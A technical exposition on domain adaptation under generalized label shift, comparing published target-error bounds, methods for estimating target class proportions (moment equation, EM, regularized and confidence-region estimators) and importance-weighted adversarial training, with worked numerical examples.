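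The causal argument makes GLS plausible but doesn't establish it for any given task. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, point out that existing work of this kind assumes an invariant transformation exists and doesn't construct one. They also report that the general problem remains open when some features cause the label and others result from it. Such mixtures are common in medicine, where age can affect the risk of a disease and the disease affects a blood marker.

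Goddard and Xiang propose a weaker invariance for some of these cases. Suppose that in every domain, the marker averages 10 in sick people and 2 in healthy people of a given age. If it averages 4 among target patients of that age, then 25% of them are sick, because 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. This works even if the effect of age on the disease has changed, but it requires knowing which feature has this stable relationship to age and the disease.

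### When the mix within a class changes

Whether GLS is plausible also depends on what has changed between domains. A new stain alters the colors of a tissue slide but may leave the size and arrangement of the cell nuclei unchanged. A new scanner may likewise preserve the outline of a mass. g can then keep these unchanged features.

A different mix of disease severity is harder to deal with. Suppose half of the cancers in the source are early and half are advanced, while in the target 80% are early. Let a feature flag 60% of early cancers and 95% of advanced ones, in both domains. It then flags 77.5% of cancers in the source and 67% in the target, so it violates GLS, although no cancer looks different from before. In general, the distribution of Z among cancers changes by

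Q(Z | cancer) − P(Z | cancer) = 0.3 × [P(Z | early) − P(Z | advanced)].

This is zero only if Z has the same distribution for early and advanced cancers. An invariant representation must therefore omit whatever makes advanced cancers easier to recognize, and a classifier that uses the representation can't detect advanced cancers at a higher rate than early ones. Features that meet this condition may exist, but they will often be less predictive than the ones g must exclude. The conflict disappears only if a representation can identify cancers perfectly at both stages, as in the noiseless case.

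If the source labels record the stage, one can avoid this problem by treating early cancer, advanced cancer and no cancer as three classes. The change in severity is then a change in class proportions, which GLS allows.

A similar idea appears under the same name in a different literature. Masserano, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference*, use "generalized label shift" for a change in both the class and a nuisance parameter ν, a quantity that affects the data but is of no interest in itself. An example is a calibration error in a measuring device. They assume that

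p(x | y, ν) = q(x | y, ν).

The invariance applies to the raw data, and there is no learned representation. The training data come from scientific simulators, for instance of cosmic rays, so ν is known during training but not when the classifier is used. The method estimates how the classifier behaves at each value of ν, then chooses cutoffs that give reliable sets of possible classes for any value of ν.

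Neither assumption implies the other. If ν is the stage of a cancer, a change in severity satisfies Masserano and colleagues' version, while a given representation Z violates P(Z|Y) = Q(Z|Y). A new scanner unlike anything in the simulations can violate their version by changing p(x | y, ν), yet leave the distribution of some useful Z unchanged within each class.

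## What the assumption guarantees about target error

If a representation Z satisfies GLS, so do the predictions Ŷ = h(Z) of any classifier h. Within each class, h therefore makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains. The overall error can still change, because the classes have different proportions in the target.

In the shared example, suppose h is right for 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. The source error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Under GLS, the target error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. It is lower because the target contains more of class 1, which h classifies more accurately.

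### A bound under GLS

Tachet des Combes and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of the worst-class error on the source,

W = max_y P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y=y),

which is 0.2 here. They call it the "balanced error rate", a name that usually means the average of the class error rates. If Z satisfies GLS, they prove that every classifier h on Z has

ε_P + ε_Q ≤ 2W.

For the proof, let e_y be the error rate within class y, which under GLS is the same in both domains. Then

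ε_P + ε_Q = Σ_y [P(Y=y) + Q(Y=y)] e_y.

Replacing each e_y by W can only increase the sum. Since the proportions add up to 1 in each domain, the result is 2W.

In the example, the two errors add up to 0.28, and the bound is 0.40. The bound could fail if the average class error replaced W. If the target proportions were 30/70 instead of 70/30, the target error would be 0.17 and the sum would be 0.32, which exceeds twice the average class error, 0.30.

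The target error is a weighted average of the class error rates, so the same argument shows that ε_Q ≤ W, which is more informative than the joint bound. In the example, it limits the target error to 0.20, whereas subtracting the source error from the joint bound gives 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The limit of 0.20 holds for all target proportions, and a target made up entirely of class 2 would reach it.

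This matters most when a rare class becomes common. In the pneumonia example, a classifier that never flags anyone has an error of 0.1% in August, but its worst-class error is 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound on its January error. A classifier that misses 10% of sick patients and flags 2% of healthy ones has a higher August error, about 2%, but its worst-class error is 10%. Under GLS, its overall error therefore can't exceed 10%, however large the outbreak.

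The worst-class error W also reveals when a representation satisfies GLS by discarding all information about the input. If g maps all inputs to one constant, h must give them all the same class, so it misclassifies every example from the other classes and W is 1.

### When the error rates within classes change

Real representations rarely satisfy GLS exactly. To cover the general case, Tachet des Combes and colleagues define the conditional error gap

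Δ = max_{y ≠ y'} |P(Ŷ=y' | Y=y) − Q(Ŷ=y' | Y=y)|.

This is the largest change between domains in the rate at which h mistakes one particular class for another. Under GLS it is zero. Their error decomposition theorem then holds for any classifier and any pair of domains with the same k classes:

|ε_P − ε_Q| ≤ ‖P_Y − Q_Y‖₁ W + 2(k − 1)Δ.

The L1 distance ‖P_Y − Q_Y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions, which is twice their total variation distance. In outline, the proof separates the effect of the proportions from the effect of the error rates:

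1. Write e_y^P and e_y^Q for the error rates within class y in the source and the target. Adding and subtracting Σ_y Q(Y=y) e_y^P gives ε_Q − ε_P = Σ_y [Q(Y=y) − P(Y=y)] e_y^P + Σ_y Q(Y=y) [e_y^Q − e_y^P].
2. Each e_y^P is at most W, so the first sum is at most ‖P_Y − Q_Y‖₁ W in absolute value.
3. The error rate within a class is the sum of k − 1 rates, one for each wrong prediction. Each of them changes by at most Δ, so the class error changes by at most (k − 1)Δ. The second sum is a weighted average of these changes and has the same limit.

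This version of the argument gives (k − 1)Δ, half of the published term. The published proof compares both domains with an adjustable mixture of their error rates. In the Δ terms, it replaces the mixture weights with 1 before choosing the weights' values, which doubles the final term.

If GLS holds in the shared example, the bound on the gap is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, while the true gap is 0.02. Because the changes in the class proportions add up to zero, the first sum is no larger than the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest class errors. This gives 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02, which equals the true gap. Under GLS, a classifier with the same source error rate in every class would have no error gap.

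Now suppose that the accuracy on class 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the target. The target error becomes 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19, so the true gap is 0.04. The conditional error gap is 0.2, and the published bound rises to 0.08 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.48. With the smaller constant it is 0.28, still seven times the true gap. Much of the looseness arises because the bound ignores signs and class sizes. The larger share of class 1 lowers the error by 0.02, and the worse accuracy on class 2 raises it by only 0.06, because 30% of the target belongs to that class.

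The two errors now add up to 0.34, which is below the joint bound of 0.40, but without GLS the sum can exceed that bound. For example, if the accuracy on class 2 fell to 0.3, the target error would be 0.28 and the sum 0.43.

The conditional error gap can be zero even when GLS fails. A new scanner might move the representations of a class without moving any of them across h's decision boundary, so the predictions wouldn't change. The data processing inequality implies that the gap Δ is at most the largest total variation distance between P(Z | Y=y) and Q(Z | Y=y) over the classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore recommend aligning the class distributions of Z while keeping the worst-class source error low.

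None of this covers a class that is missing from the source. If 10% of the target belongs to a new class, a classifier that can predict only the source classes misclassifies that entire 10%, even if W is zero. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) derives an upper bound on the target error for domains with different sets of classes, counting all the classes that occur only in the target as one additional class.

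### What a feature map cannot correct

Even when the distribution of Z within each class is the same in the source and target, the joint distributions of Z and Y differ if the class proportions do. Luo and Ren prove that no feature map g can remove this difference, because g changes the inputs but not the labels. In the shared example, class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 70% of the target under every g. Luo and Ren therefore describe an adapted model by its feature map g, classifier h and class weights w.

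If g satisfies GLS, some classifier has zero error in both domains when the class distributions of Z don't overlap, but every classifier makes errors in both when some of them do. The overlap causes these errors, and would do so even if the class proportions were equal. Luo and Ren's conclusion that every feature map is "error-prone" under label shift is too strong, as another of their own results shows.

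When the joint distributions differ, some classifiers have different errors in the two domains. A classifier that always predicts class 1 errs on 50% of the source and 30% of the target. But in the two-valued representation, where 80% of class 1 lands on a and 80% of class 2 on b, a classifier that predicts class 1 on a and class 2 on b errs on 20% of each class, so its error is 20% in both domains.

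The weights also affect which classifier is best. Suppose the target proportions were 90/10 and this two-valued representation satisfied GLS. Then 18% of target examples would be in class 1 at b, and 8% would be in class 2 at b. A classifier trained on the unweighted source predicts class 2 at b and errs on 20% of the target, whereas always predicting class 1 would err on only 10%. GLS thus limits the error of the source classifier without making it the best choice for the target. Luo and Ren show that, with the true class weights, the best classifier of Z on the reweighted source distribution is also the best on the target.

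### Two upper bounds and the number of classes

Luo and Ren also give an upper bound that includes the weights. Let P^w be the reweighted source distribution and M the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss counts errors. Then

|ε_{P^w} − ε_Q| ≤ 2M [TV(P^w_Y, Q_Y) + A].

The first term in the brackets is the remaining difference in class proportions. The second, A, is the smaller of two weighted averages over classes of the total variation distance between P(Z | Y=y) and Q(Z | Y=y). One average uses the reweighted source proportions as weights, and the other uses the target proportions. The bound applies to any bounded loss and to real-valued labels.

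The bound follows from turning P^w into Q in two steps. Changing the class proportions moves the joint distribution of Z and Y by at most TV(P^w_Y, Q_Y), and then replacing the distribution of Z within each class moves it by at most the average distance between the old and new distributions. The order of the steps determines which class proportions weight the average. If a loss lies between 0 and M, its expected value changes by at most M times the total distance moved, so this bound is also twice as large as necessary.

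With the true weights, the first term is zero. Under GLS the second is also zero, so the reweighted source error equals the target error. In the example, both errors are 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.13. The error decomposition theorem gives the same equality if P^w replaces P.

The table compares both published bounds in the example. It treats the prediction Ŷ as the representation, as Luo and Ren do, so that the bounds are comparable.

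| | True gap | Tachet des Combes and colleagues | Luo and Ren |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLS holds, source unweighted | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Class 2 accuracy falls to 0.6, source unweighted | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Class 2 accuracy falls to 0.6, source reweighted | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Tachet des Combes and colleagues' bound has the smaller term for class proportions because it multiplies the difference in proportions by W. Luo and Ren's bound has the smaller term for changes within classes because it averages those changes over the classes, whereas the other bound multiplies the largest change by 2(k − 1). Luo and Ren's bound is therefore tighter once reweighting removes the class-proportion terms.

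This advantage can become very large as the number of classes grows. Office-Home, an image benchmark that both papers use, has 65 classes. Suppose the classes have the same proportions in both domains, and within each class one mistake becomes five percentage points more common in the target. The true error gap is then 0.05. Luo and Ren's bound is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, while the error decomposition gives 2 × 64 × 0.05 = 6.4, which is uninformative because no error gap can exceed 1. With 65 classes, the decomposition's bound falls below 1 only if every such change is below about 0.8 percentage points.

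Luo and Ren claim that their within-class term is strictly smaller whenever there are more than two classes, but one step of their argument is wrong. That step requires kΔ to be at least twice the largest total variation distance between the source and target predictions for any class. This can fail because Δ leaves out changes in the rate of correct predictions. With three classes, suppose both wrong predictions for a class become 0.1 more common and the correct one 0.2 less common. Then kΔ is only 0.3, while twice the total variation distance is 0.4.

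The term based on total variation distance is still never larger than the one based on Δ, because the distance for each class is at most (k − 1)Δ. The distance reaches that value when every wrong prediction becomes more common by Δ, and the two terms are equal if this happens in every class. The difference is large when only a few kinds of mistake become more common in each class. This seems more likely when there are many classes, since a car is more easily mistaken for a bus than for a plant.

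Luo and Ren's bound can also be much larger than in the table when it is applied to the full representation. If a new scanner leaves a trace in Z that identifies the domain, the total variation distance within every class is 1 and the bound is useless, even if h does not use the trace. The conditional error gap would be zero in that case because it depends only on predictions.

### When the same representation means different things

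Upper bounds show that GLS and correct weights are enough for the errors to agree. Luo and Ren also look for a sense in which GLS is necessary, and for this they compare posteriors, the probabilities of each class given Z. Let D be a variable that records whether an example comes from the source or the target, and suppose that each supplies half of the examples. Their lower bound is

∫ max{p^w(z), q(z)} JS(P^w(Y | Z=z), Q(Y | Z=z)) dz ≥ I(Z; D | Y).

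The left side measures how much the class probabilities for a given representation differ between the two domains. The right side contains the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about the domain once the class is known. This information is zero exactly when GLS holds. If the domains have unequal numbers of examples, only the constant in front of the right side changes.

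The main step of the proof is to split the information that Z and Y together carry about the domain in two ways:

I(Y; D) + I(Z; D | Y) = I(Z; D) + I(Y; D | Z).

Luo and Ren assume that I(Y; D) is at least I(Z; D), so class proportions differ between domains at least as much as the overall distributions of Z do. It follows that I(Y; D | Z) is at least I(Z; D | Y), and the integral is at least I(Y; D | Z).

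For example, in the second of the two targets with identical unlabeled data, 60% of class 1 and two thirds of class 2 land on a. With the true weights, the reweighted source has the same class proportions and the same overall distribution of Z as this target. However, the probability of class 1 at a is 0.90 in the reweighted source and 0.68 in the target, while at b it is 0.37 in the reweighted source and 0.74 in the target. Both sides of the inequality are about 0.052. A domain discriminator could not distinguish the reweighted source from the target, but the source classifier is wrong about most of the target examples at b.

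The assumption about I(Y; D) limits what the theorem establishes. With the true weights, the class proportions match, so I(Y; D) is zero and the theorem applies only if the overall distributions of Z also match. The theorem therefore does not cover harmless violations of GLS, such as a scanner trace that h ignores. Luo and Ren argue that training reduces the difference between the distributions of Z. They also prove that the assumption holds whenever g satisfies GLS, but then the right side of the inequality is zero and the theorem is trivial.

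The bound also concerns posteriors rather than errors. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.68 for class 1 differ, but both lead to a prediction of class 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues connect GLS to errors in a separate theorem, which also involves how closely the reweighted source distribution of Z matches the target distribution.

### Which terms one can measure

Source labels are enough to estimate the worst-class error, although the estimate is noisy if some class has few held-out examples. Under GLS, one can also estimate the target class proportions from unlabeled data. Estimating the conditional error gap requires target labels.

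Replacing those classes with h's own predictions doesn't help. Judged against its own predictions, h makes no mistakes on the target, so the estimated gap is the largest rate of confusion on the source. In the shared example, that estimate is 0.2 whether the target accuracy on class 2 is 0.8 or 0.6.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues present their decomposition as an improvement on older bounds, which involve the unknown best labeling rule for Z in each domain. In the paper's public NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that the conditional error gap needs target labels by definition, and called the theorem "a mere transformed form" of the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. The reviewer raised the score after the authors' response. The meta-review described the theory as solid and the experiments as the main concern.

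The conditional error gap in the bound remains unknown without target labels, and no theorem could remove this unknown part. The two targets with identical unlabeled data have errors of 20% and 48%, and W is 0.2 for both. The conditional error gap is zero for the first target and about 0.47 for the second, which pushes the second target's bound above 1. Any quantity computed from source labels and unlabeled target inputs is the same for both targets, so a valid bound made only of such quantities would have to allow an error of 48% for both.

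But the new decomposition can lead to a different choice of representation than the older bound. If a representation separates the classes perfectly and satisfies GLS, W and Δ are both zero, so the new bound on the error gap is zero. Reducing the measurable terms of the older bound can move g away from this representation, as happens with DANN when class proportions change, whereas reducing the worst-class source error doesn't penalize it.

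None of the measurable terms in the new decomposition compares source and target representations, so by itself the decomposition gives a training algorithm only the source error to minimize. Justifying distribution matching without target labels requires extra conditions under which a match between the reweighted source and the target implies generalized label shift (GLS).

Other bounds for changing class proportions also keep a term that requires target labels:

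- *CASUAL* (2023) replaces the distance between overall distributions with one that compares where each class occurs at all, regardless of how often. This avoids the penalty for unequal proportions. The bound retains the smallest combined error that one classifier can reach on both domains, and the method assumes that this error is small.
- *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) separates the ratios of class proportions from the ratios of class distributions, and retains a term for disagreement between the source and target labeling rules.
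- *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) considers slight violations of label shift on raw inputs. Its bound then gains a term that depends on the average of |1 − p(X | Y)/q(X | Y)| over the target. If every input that can occur in a source class can also occur in the same target class, this average is twice the mean total variation distance within classes, as in Luo and Ren's bound.

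Additional labeled domains can supply some of the missing information. Wu and colleagues' *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components* uses conditionally invariant components to identify adaptation methods whose target error is much larger than their source error.

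## Estimating target class proportions from predictions

Without target labels, one cannot observe the class weights w_y, but one can run the classifier on the target inputs and count its predictions. These counts can give the wrong class proportions. The pneumonia classifier from the previous section misses 10% of sick patients and flags 2% of healthy ones. In August, when 0.1% of patients are sick, it flags about 2.1% of all patients, and nearly all of these are false alarms.

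Someone who knows the two error rates can correct the count. If a share π of patients is sick, the classifier flags a share 0.9π + 0.02(1 − π), and setting this equal to the observed share of flagged patients gives π = 0.1%. The same correction turns the 6.4% flagged during the January outbreak into the true 5%. The correction works as long as the error rate within each class is the same in both months.

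### The moment equation

With more classes, the correction becomes a system of linear equations. Let C be the joint table of predicted and true classes on the source, with entries C_{y,y'} = P(Ŷ=y, Y=y'). Let μ_y = Q(Ŷ=y) be the share of target examples that h assigns to class y. Labeled source data are enough to estimate C, and estimating μ takes no labels at all. If Z satisfies GLS, then μ = Cw:

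1. Split the target predictions by true class: Q(Ŷ=y) = Σ_{y'} Q(Ŷ=y | Y=y') Q(Y=y').
2. Under GLS, h makes each prediction equally often within a class in both domains, so replace Q(Ŷ=y | Y=y') with P(Ŷ=y | Y=y').
3. Write Q(Y=y') as w_{y'} P(Y=y'). The product of P(Ŷ=y | Y=y') and P(Y=y') is C_{y,y'}.

If C has an inverse, w = C⁻¹μ. Lipton and colleagues derived this equation in 2018 for label shift on raw inputs, where step 2 holds for every classifier. They were unaware that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the result to GLS. Step 2 requires only that the conditional error gap Δ is zero, which is a weaker condition than GLS.

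In the shared example, h is right for 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2, and each class makes up half of the source. With predictions in the rows and true classes in the columns,

C = [[0.45, 0.10], [0.05, 0.40]] and μ = (0.69, 0.31).

Solving 0.45w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 0.69 and 0.05w₁ + 0.40w₂ = 0.31 gives w = (1.4, 0.6). The estimated target share of class 1 is 0.5 × 1.4 = 70%, which is correct. The plain count of 69% is also close, but only because h's errors nearly cancel. Of all target examples, 7% are in class 1 but classified as class 2, and 6% are in class 2 but classified as class 1.

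The method requires that every target class occur in the source and that C be invertible. Lipton and colleagues consider invertibility typical if the classifier predicts each class more often for its true members than for members of any other class, but this condition does not guarantee invertibility when there are four or more classes. Suppose h is right 40% of the time in each of four classes. It confuses classes 1 and 2 with each other 10% of the time, does the same with classes 3 and 4, and predicts each of the two remaining classes 25% of the time. A target split evenly between classes 1 and 2 then produces the same predictions as one split evenly between classes 3 and 4, 25% for each class, so C is not invertible. One can check C on labeled source data before relying on it.

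### When the error rates change

If the accuracy on class 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the target and everything else stays as before, GLS no longer holds. The classifier assigns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the target to class 1, so μ = (0.75, 0.25). C depends only on the source, so it doesn't change. The solution is now w ≈ (1.57, 0.43), which puts the estimated target share of class 1 at 79% instead of the true 70%.

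Both weights are positive, imply proportions that add up to 1, and reproduce μ exactly, so they violate no constraint. The correction makes the estimate less accurate than the plain count of 75%. The loss of accuracy moves 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the target from one prediction to the other. Solving the equations divides this by 0.7, the difference between the rates at which h predicts class 1 in the two classes (0.9 and 0.2), which gives an error of 8.6 percentage points.

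Under GLS, h must assign between 20% and 90% of the target to class 1. A share outside that range leads to a negative weight, which reveals a violation. This is the only warning sign when there are as many predicted labels as classes, because an invertible C then always gives an exact solution. Dividing the predictions more finely, for instance into confident and unconfident ones, gives more equations than unknowns, so a poor fit is evidence against GLS. A good fit doesn't rule out a violation that resembles a change in class proportions.

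This kind of error occurs with real images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on the USPS handwritten digits, keeping only 30% of the examples of 0 to 4, and applied it to MNIST, another digit set. Without adaptation, the network labeled 38% of the target's nines and 24% of its sixes as fours. The estimated weight for fours was 4.21, but the true weight was 2.16. Across all ten digits, the estimated weights were at a Euclidean distance of 2.31 from the true ones. Setting every weight to 1, which ignores the shift, would have given a distance of 2.16.

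### Noise and the quadratic program

The same division also magnifies sampling error in μ. With 1,000 target inputs, the share of predictions for class 1 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes 2.1 points after division by 0.7. If the classifier is right on only 55% of each class, the divisor is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the standard error of the estimated proportion rises to 16 points.

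The divisor is also an estimate, and with 500 source examples per class its standard error is about 0.03, so an estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.10 would not be very surprising. In smaller samples, the estimated divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero, which can make the estimated weights arbitrarily large.

With more classes, the smallest singular value of C replaces the divisor. It is the smallest factor by which C can scale a vector's length, and C is ill-conditioned when this value is small compared with the largest singular value. Lipton and colleagues give a bound on the squared error of w that grows with 1 over the square of the smallest singular value. That value is about 0.35 in the shared example and 0.05 for the weak classifier, so the bound is almost 50 times larger for the weak classifier, other things being equal. A rare class also lowers the smallest singular value. In the August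 pneumonia data, it would be 0.001 even for a perfect classifier, because only one patient in a thousand is sick.

Because of this instability, Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace matrix inversion with a quadratic program:

minimize ½‖μ̂ − Ĉw‖² subject to w_y ≥ 0 for every y and Σ_y w_y P(Y=y) = 1.

The hats mark estimates from finite samples. The solution is quick to compute, and under GLS it approaches the true weights as the estimates improve, provided C is invertible.

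The program gives only limited help with noise. The columns of Ĉ add up to the source proportions, so if Ĉ and those proportions come from the same sample, plain inversion already satisfies the second constraint. The two methods therefore differ only when inversion produces a negative weight or Ĉ has no inverse. Suppose the weak classifier assigns 57 of 100 target inputs to class 1, when the expected number is 52. Inversion gives w = (2.4, −0.4). The quadratic program gives (2, 0), which is possible but implies that the target contains no class 2. When GLS fails as in the example above, the program returns the same wrong weights as inversion, (1.57, 0.43).

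### Regularized and likelihood estimators

A regularized estimator accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* estimates the difference θ = w − 1 by minimizing

‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ_C‖θ‖,

where b̂ is the difference between the target and source shares of each predicted class, and Δ_C is an upper bound on the error in Ĉ. The penalty pulls θ toward zero, so that every weight moves toward 1. A second step multiplies the estimate by a number λ between 0 and 1, and the final weights are 1 + λθ̂. If θ̂ were exactly right in the shared example, λ = ½ would give (1.2, 0.8). That is a poor choice with plenty of data but can be a good one with little. In the paper's experiments with small target samples, weights applied only in part gave at least 10% better accuracy than either full weights or none.

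Likelihood estimators use the classifier's probabilities, not just its predicted labels. The EM algorithm described earlier looks for the weights w_y that maximize the average of log Σ_y w_y f_y(x) over the target inputs, where f_y(x) is the estimated source probability of class y. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that EM and the moment method both look for weights that make the reweighted source distribution match the target. The moment method compares distributions of predicted labels, while EM compares distributions of whole probability vectors. Predicted labels don't distinguish a 51% prediction from a 99% one, and the paper attributes the moment method's extra error to this loss of information. In its experiments, the mean squared error of EM was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the moment method, depending on the size of the shift.

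However, EM needs calibrated probabilities, which means that among source inputs given the same vector of probabilities, the classes must occur in those proportions. In the two-valued representation, the source probability of class 1 is 0.8 at a and 0.2 at b, and 62% of the target is at a. Suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead. EM then estimates the target share of class 1 as the π that solves 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.62, which is 63%. The moment equation gives the correct 70%, because C measures how often the predictions are right, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, so EM without recalibration can do worse than the simpler moment equation.

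### Recent estimators and confidence regions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved both the estimates and how their uncertainty is quantified. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) use the class proportions among the most confident target predictions as a first estimate. They then go through the other inputs in order of decreasing confidence, adjusting each prediction with the current estimate and using the result to update that estimate. This method consistently beat EM on MNIST and the image dataset CIFAR-10, and it requires a weaker form of calibration. But it relies on confident predictions nearly always being right, which may not hold for images from a new scanner.

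For real-valued labels, there is no finite table C to invert. In *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) estimate the ratio of label densities in stages, starting from a guess. In large samples, their final estimators of target quantities, such as an average outcome, have the smallest variance within a broad class of estimators.

A single estimate of w can give false confidence in whatever depends on it. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show this for prediction sets, which list several possible classes and should contain the true one 90% of the time. With 100 examples from each domain, sets based on estimated weights fell well short of that rate. Their remedy is a confidence region for the weights:

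1. Compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ.
2. Keep every nonnegative w that solves the moment equation for some C and μ within these intervals. A set of linear inequalities describes this region exactly.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each weight in the region by linear programming.

The resulting intervals are valid for finite samples and never wider than those from an earlier method that propagates intervals through each step of solving the equations.

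In the shared example, suppose every interval extends 0.01 on either side of the true value. The region then allows values from 1.31 to 1.49 for the first weight, whose true value is 1.4. If the target accuracy on class 2 falls to 0.6, the same calculation gives a range of 1.49 to 1.66, which excludes the true weight. More data would only narrow this range around the wrong value.

Some departures from label shift do limited harm. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) proves finite-sample error bounds for the maximum likelihood estimator that EM computes. These bounds remain useful if a small part of the target comes from another distribution, whatever it is. But a small contamination can still cause a noticeable error. In the shared example, replacing a random 10% of the target with inputs that h always assigns to class 1 would change μ to about (0.72, 0.28)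 and raise the moment equation's estimate of the class 1 share from 70% to 74%.

Apart from this tolerance, the guarantees in all four papers assume that label shift holds in the space where the method operates. For a method that operates on Z, this assumption is GLS.

### Weights that reproduce themselves

If label shift holds on the raw inputs, one can train a classifier, fix it, and then estimate the class weights w. This order does not work for GLS, because whether GLS holds depends on the learned feature map g. While g is still changing, the estimate of w is reliable only if the features Z already satisfy GLS, or at least if the classifier h has the same per-class error rates in both domains. But the training meant to produce GLS requires w, which determines the reweighted source distribution that the target features should match.

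Importance-weighted training deals with this circularity by alternating between the two tasks, starting with every weight equal to 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a lemma about where this can stop. Suppose the source error is zero and, for some current weights w̃, the reweighted source distribution of Z equals the target distribution. Then the new estimate C⁻¹μ is w̃ again. The proof is short:

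1. With no source errors, C is diagonal and its entries are the source proportions P(Y=y).
2. Since the distributions of Z match, so do the distributions of predictions, which means that μ_y = w̃_y P(Y=y).
3. Dividing μ_y by P(Y=y) gives w̃_y.

The argument doesn't use the true weights, so once the source and target features match, the estimate is stable whether or not it is correct. Wrong weights can persist if target examples of one class lie in the same part of feature space as source examples of another class.

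The lemma holds even when the source error is nonzero. If the distributions of Z match under w̃, then μ = Cw̃, so the estimate is w̃ whenever C is invertible. Switching to EM would not solve the problem, because it also returns w̃ when the probabilities are calibrated and C is invertible.

DANN matches the unweighted distributions, so w̃ is 1 for every class. If its training succeeded completely, the target class proportions estimated from the moment equation would equal the source proportions.

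When the source error is zero, the moment equation simplifies to w_y = μ_y/P(Y=y), so estimating the weights reduces to counting predictions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues criticize an earlier method for basing its weights on the labels the classifier predicts for target data, which are not guaranteed to be accurate. Their own estimator also relies increasingly on these predicted labels as the source error approaches zero.

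They also give a condition under which the estimate improves. With zero source error, the new weight for a class is at least as close to the true weight as the current one if the share of target predictions for that class lies between its true share and the share implied by its current weight. In the shared example, weights of 1 imply 50% for class 1, and the true share is 70%. If h assigns 60% of the target to class 1, the new weights are (1.2, 0.8), which are closer to the true weights. If it assigns 45%, they are (0.9, 1.1), which are further away. Checking the condition requires the true target proportions. In their experiments, the condition held for most classes, but not for all of them early in training. They say they do not fully understand how the weights evolve.

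In the digit experiment, the alternation worked fairly well. The final weights were a distance of 0.38 from the true ones, compared with 1.15 for weights computed from DANN's predictions. The remaining error reflected confusion between particular digits. The network labeled 11% of the target's sevens as nines, and the estimated weight was too low for sevens (0.55 instead of 0.70) and too high for nines (0.78 instead of 0.66).

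Outside information about the target proportions would remove the circularity. For instance, a random sample of 200 labeled target examples would estimate the 70% share of class 1 with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, without any assumption about Z.

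## Importance-weighted adversarial training

DANN forces errors when class proportions change because it compares the target with the unweighted source distribution. Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose the importance-weighted domain adversarial network (IWDAN), which keeps DANN's three networks but compares the target with the source distribution reweighted by class weights w. IWDAN re-estimates these weights during training.

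### What the target features should match

If Z satisfies GLS, the overall target distribution of Z equals the reweighted source distribution:

Q(Z) = Σ_y Q(Y=y) Q(Z | Y=y) = Σ_y w_y P(Y=y) P(Z | Y=y) = P^w(Z).

The middle step uses GLS and the definition of the class weights, as in the derivation of the moment equation. In the two-valued representation, where 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 map to a, half of the source examples map to a before weighting. Weighting changes this share to 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.62, which equals the target's share.

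If GLS holds, the equation holds with the true weights. But the equation can also hold when GLS does not, as in the second of the two targets with identical unlabeled data.

Matching P^w(Z) removes the conflict in DANN. In the shared example, DANN's domain loss pushes g away from a representation that separates the classes and satisfies GLS, because the discriminator can use the difference in class proportions to tell the domains apart. With weights of 1.4 and 0.6, the 500 source examples in each class count as 700 and 300, as in the target. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere, so the domain loss no longer pushes g away from that representation.

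### The weighted domain loss

For a batch of s source examples (x_i, y_i) and s target inputs x'_i, IWDAN's domain loss is

L^w_domain = −(1/s) Σ_i [w_{y_i} log d(g(x_i)) + log(1 − d(g(x'_i)))].

The only change from DANN is the factor w_{y_i}. The class affects the loss only through this multiplier, and the discriminator still does not receive it as input. Because the quadratic program's second constraint ensures that the weights average 1 over the source, the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues holds with p^w(z) in place of p(z). Training g against an ideal discriminator therefore minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P^w(Z) and Q(Z).

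Even partly correct weights help. With weights of (1.2, 0.8), the reweighted source is 60% class 1. If h classifies the source perfectly and the reweighted source and target representations align exactly, h assigns 60% of the target to class 1. It must then misclassify at least 10% of the target, compared with 20% under DANN. In general, this minimum is the total variation distance between the class proportions of the reweighted source and the target.

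### The algorithm, step by step

Training goes like this:

1. Set every weight to 1, so that the first epoch (one pass through the data) uses DANN's domain loss.
2. At the start of each epoch, set the table C and the vector μ to zero.
3. Draw a batch of labeled source examples and an equally large batch of target inputs.
4. Update the three networks. The discriminator d changes so as to lower the weighted domain loss, g so as to raise it, and g and h together so as to lower a weighted classification loss.
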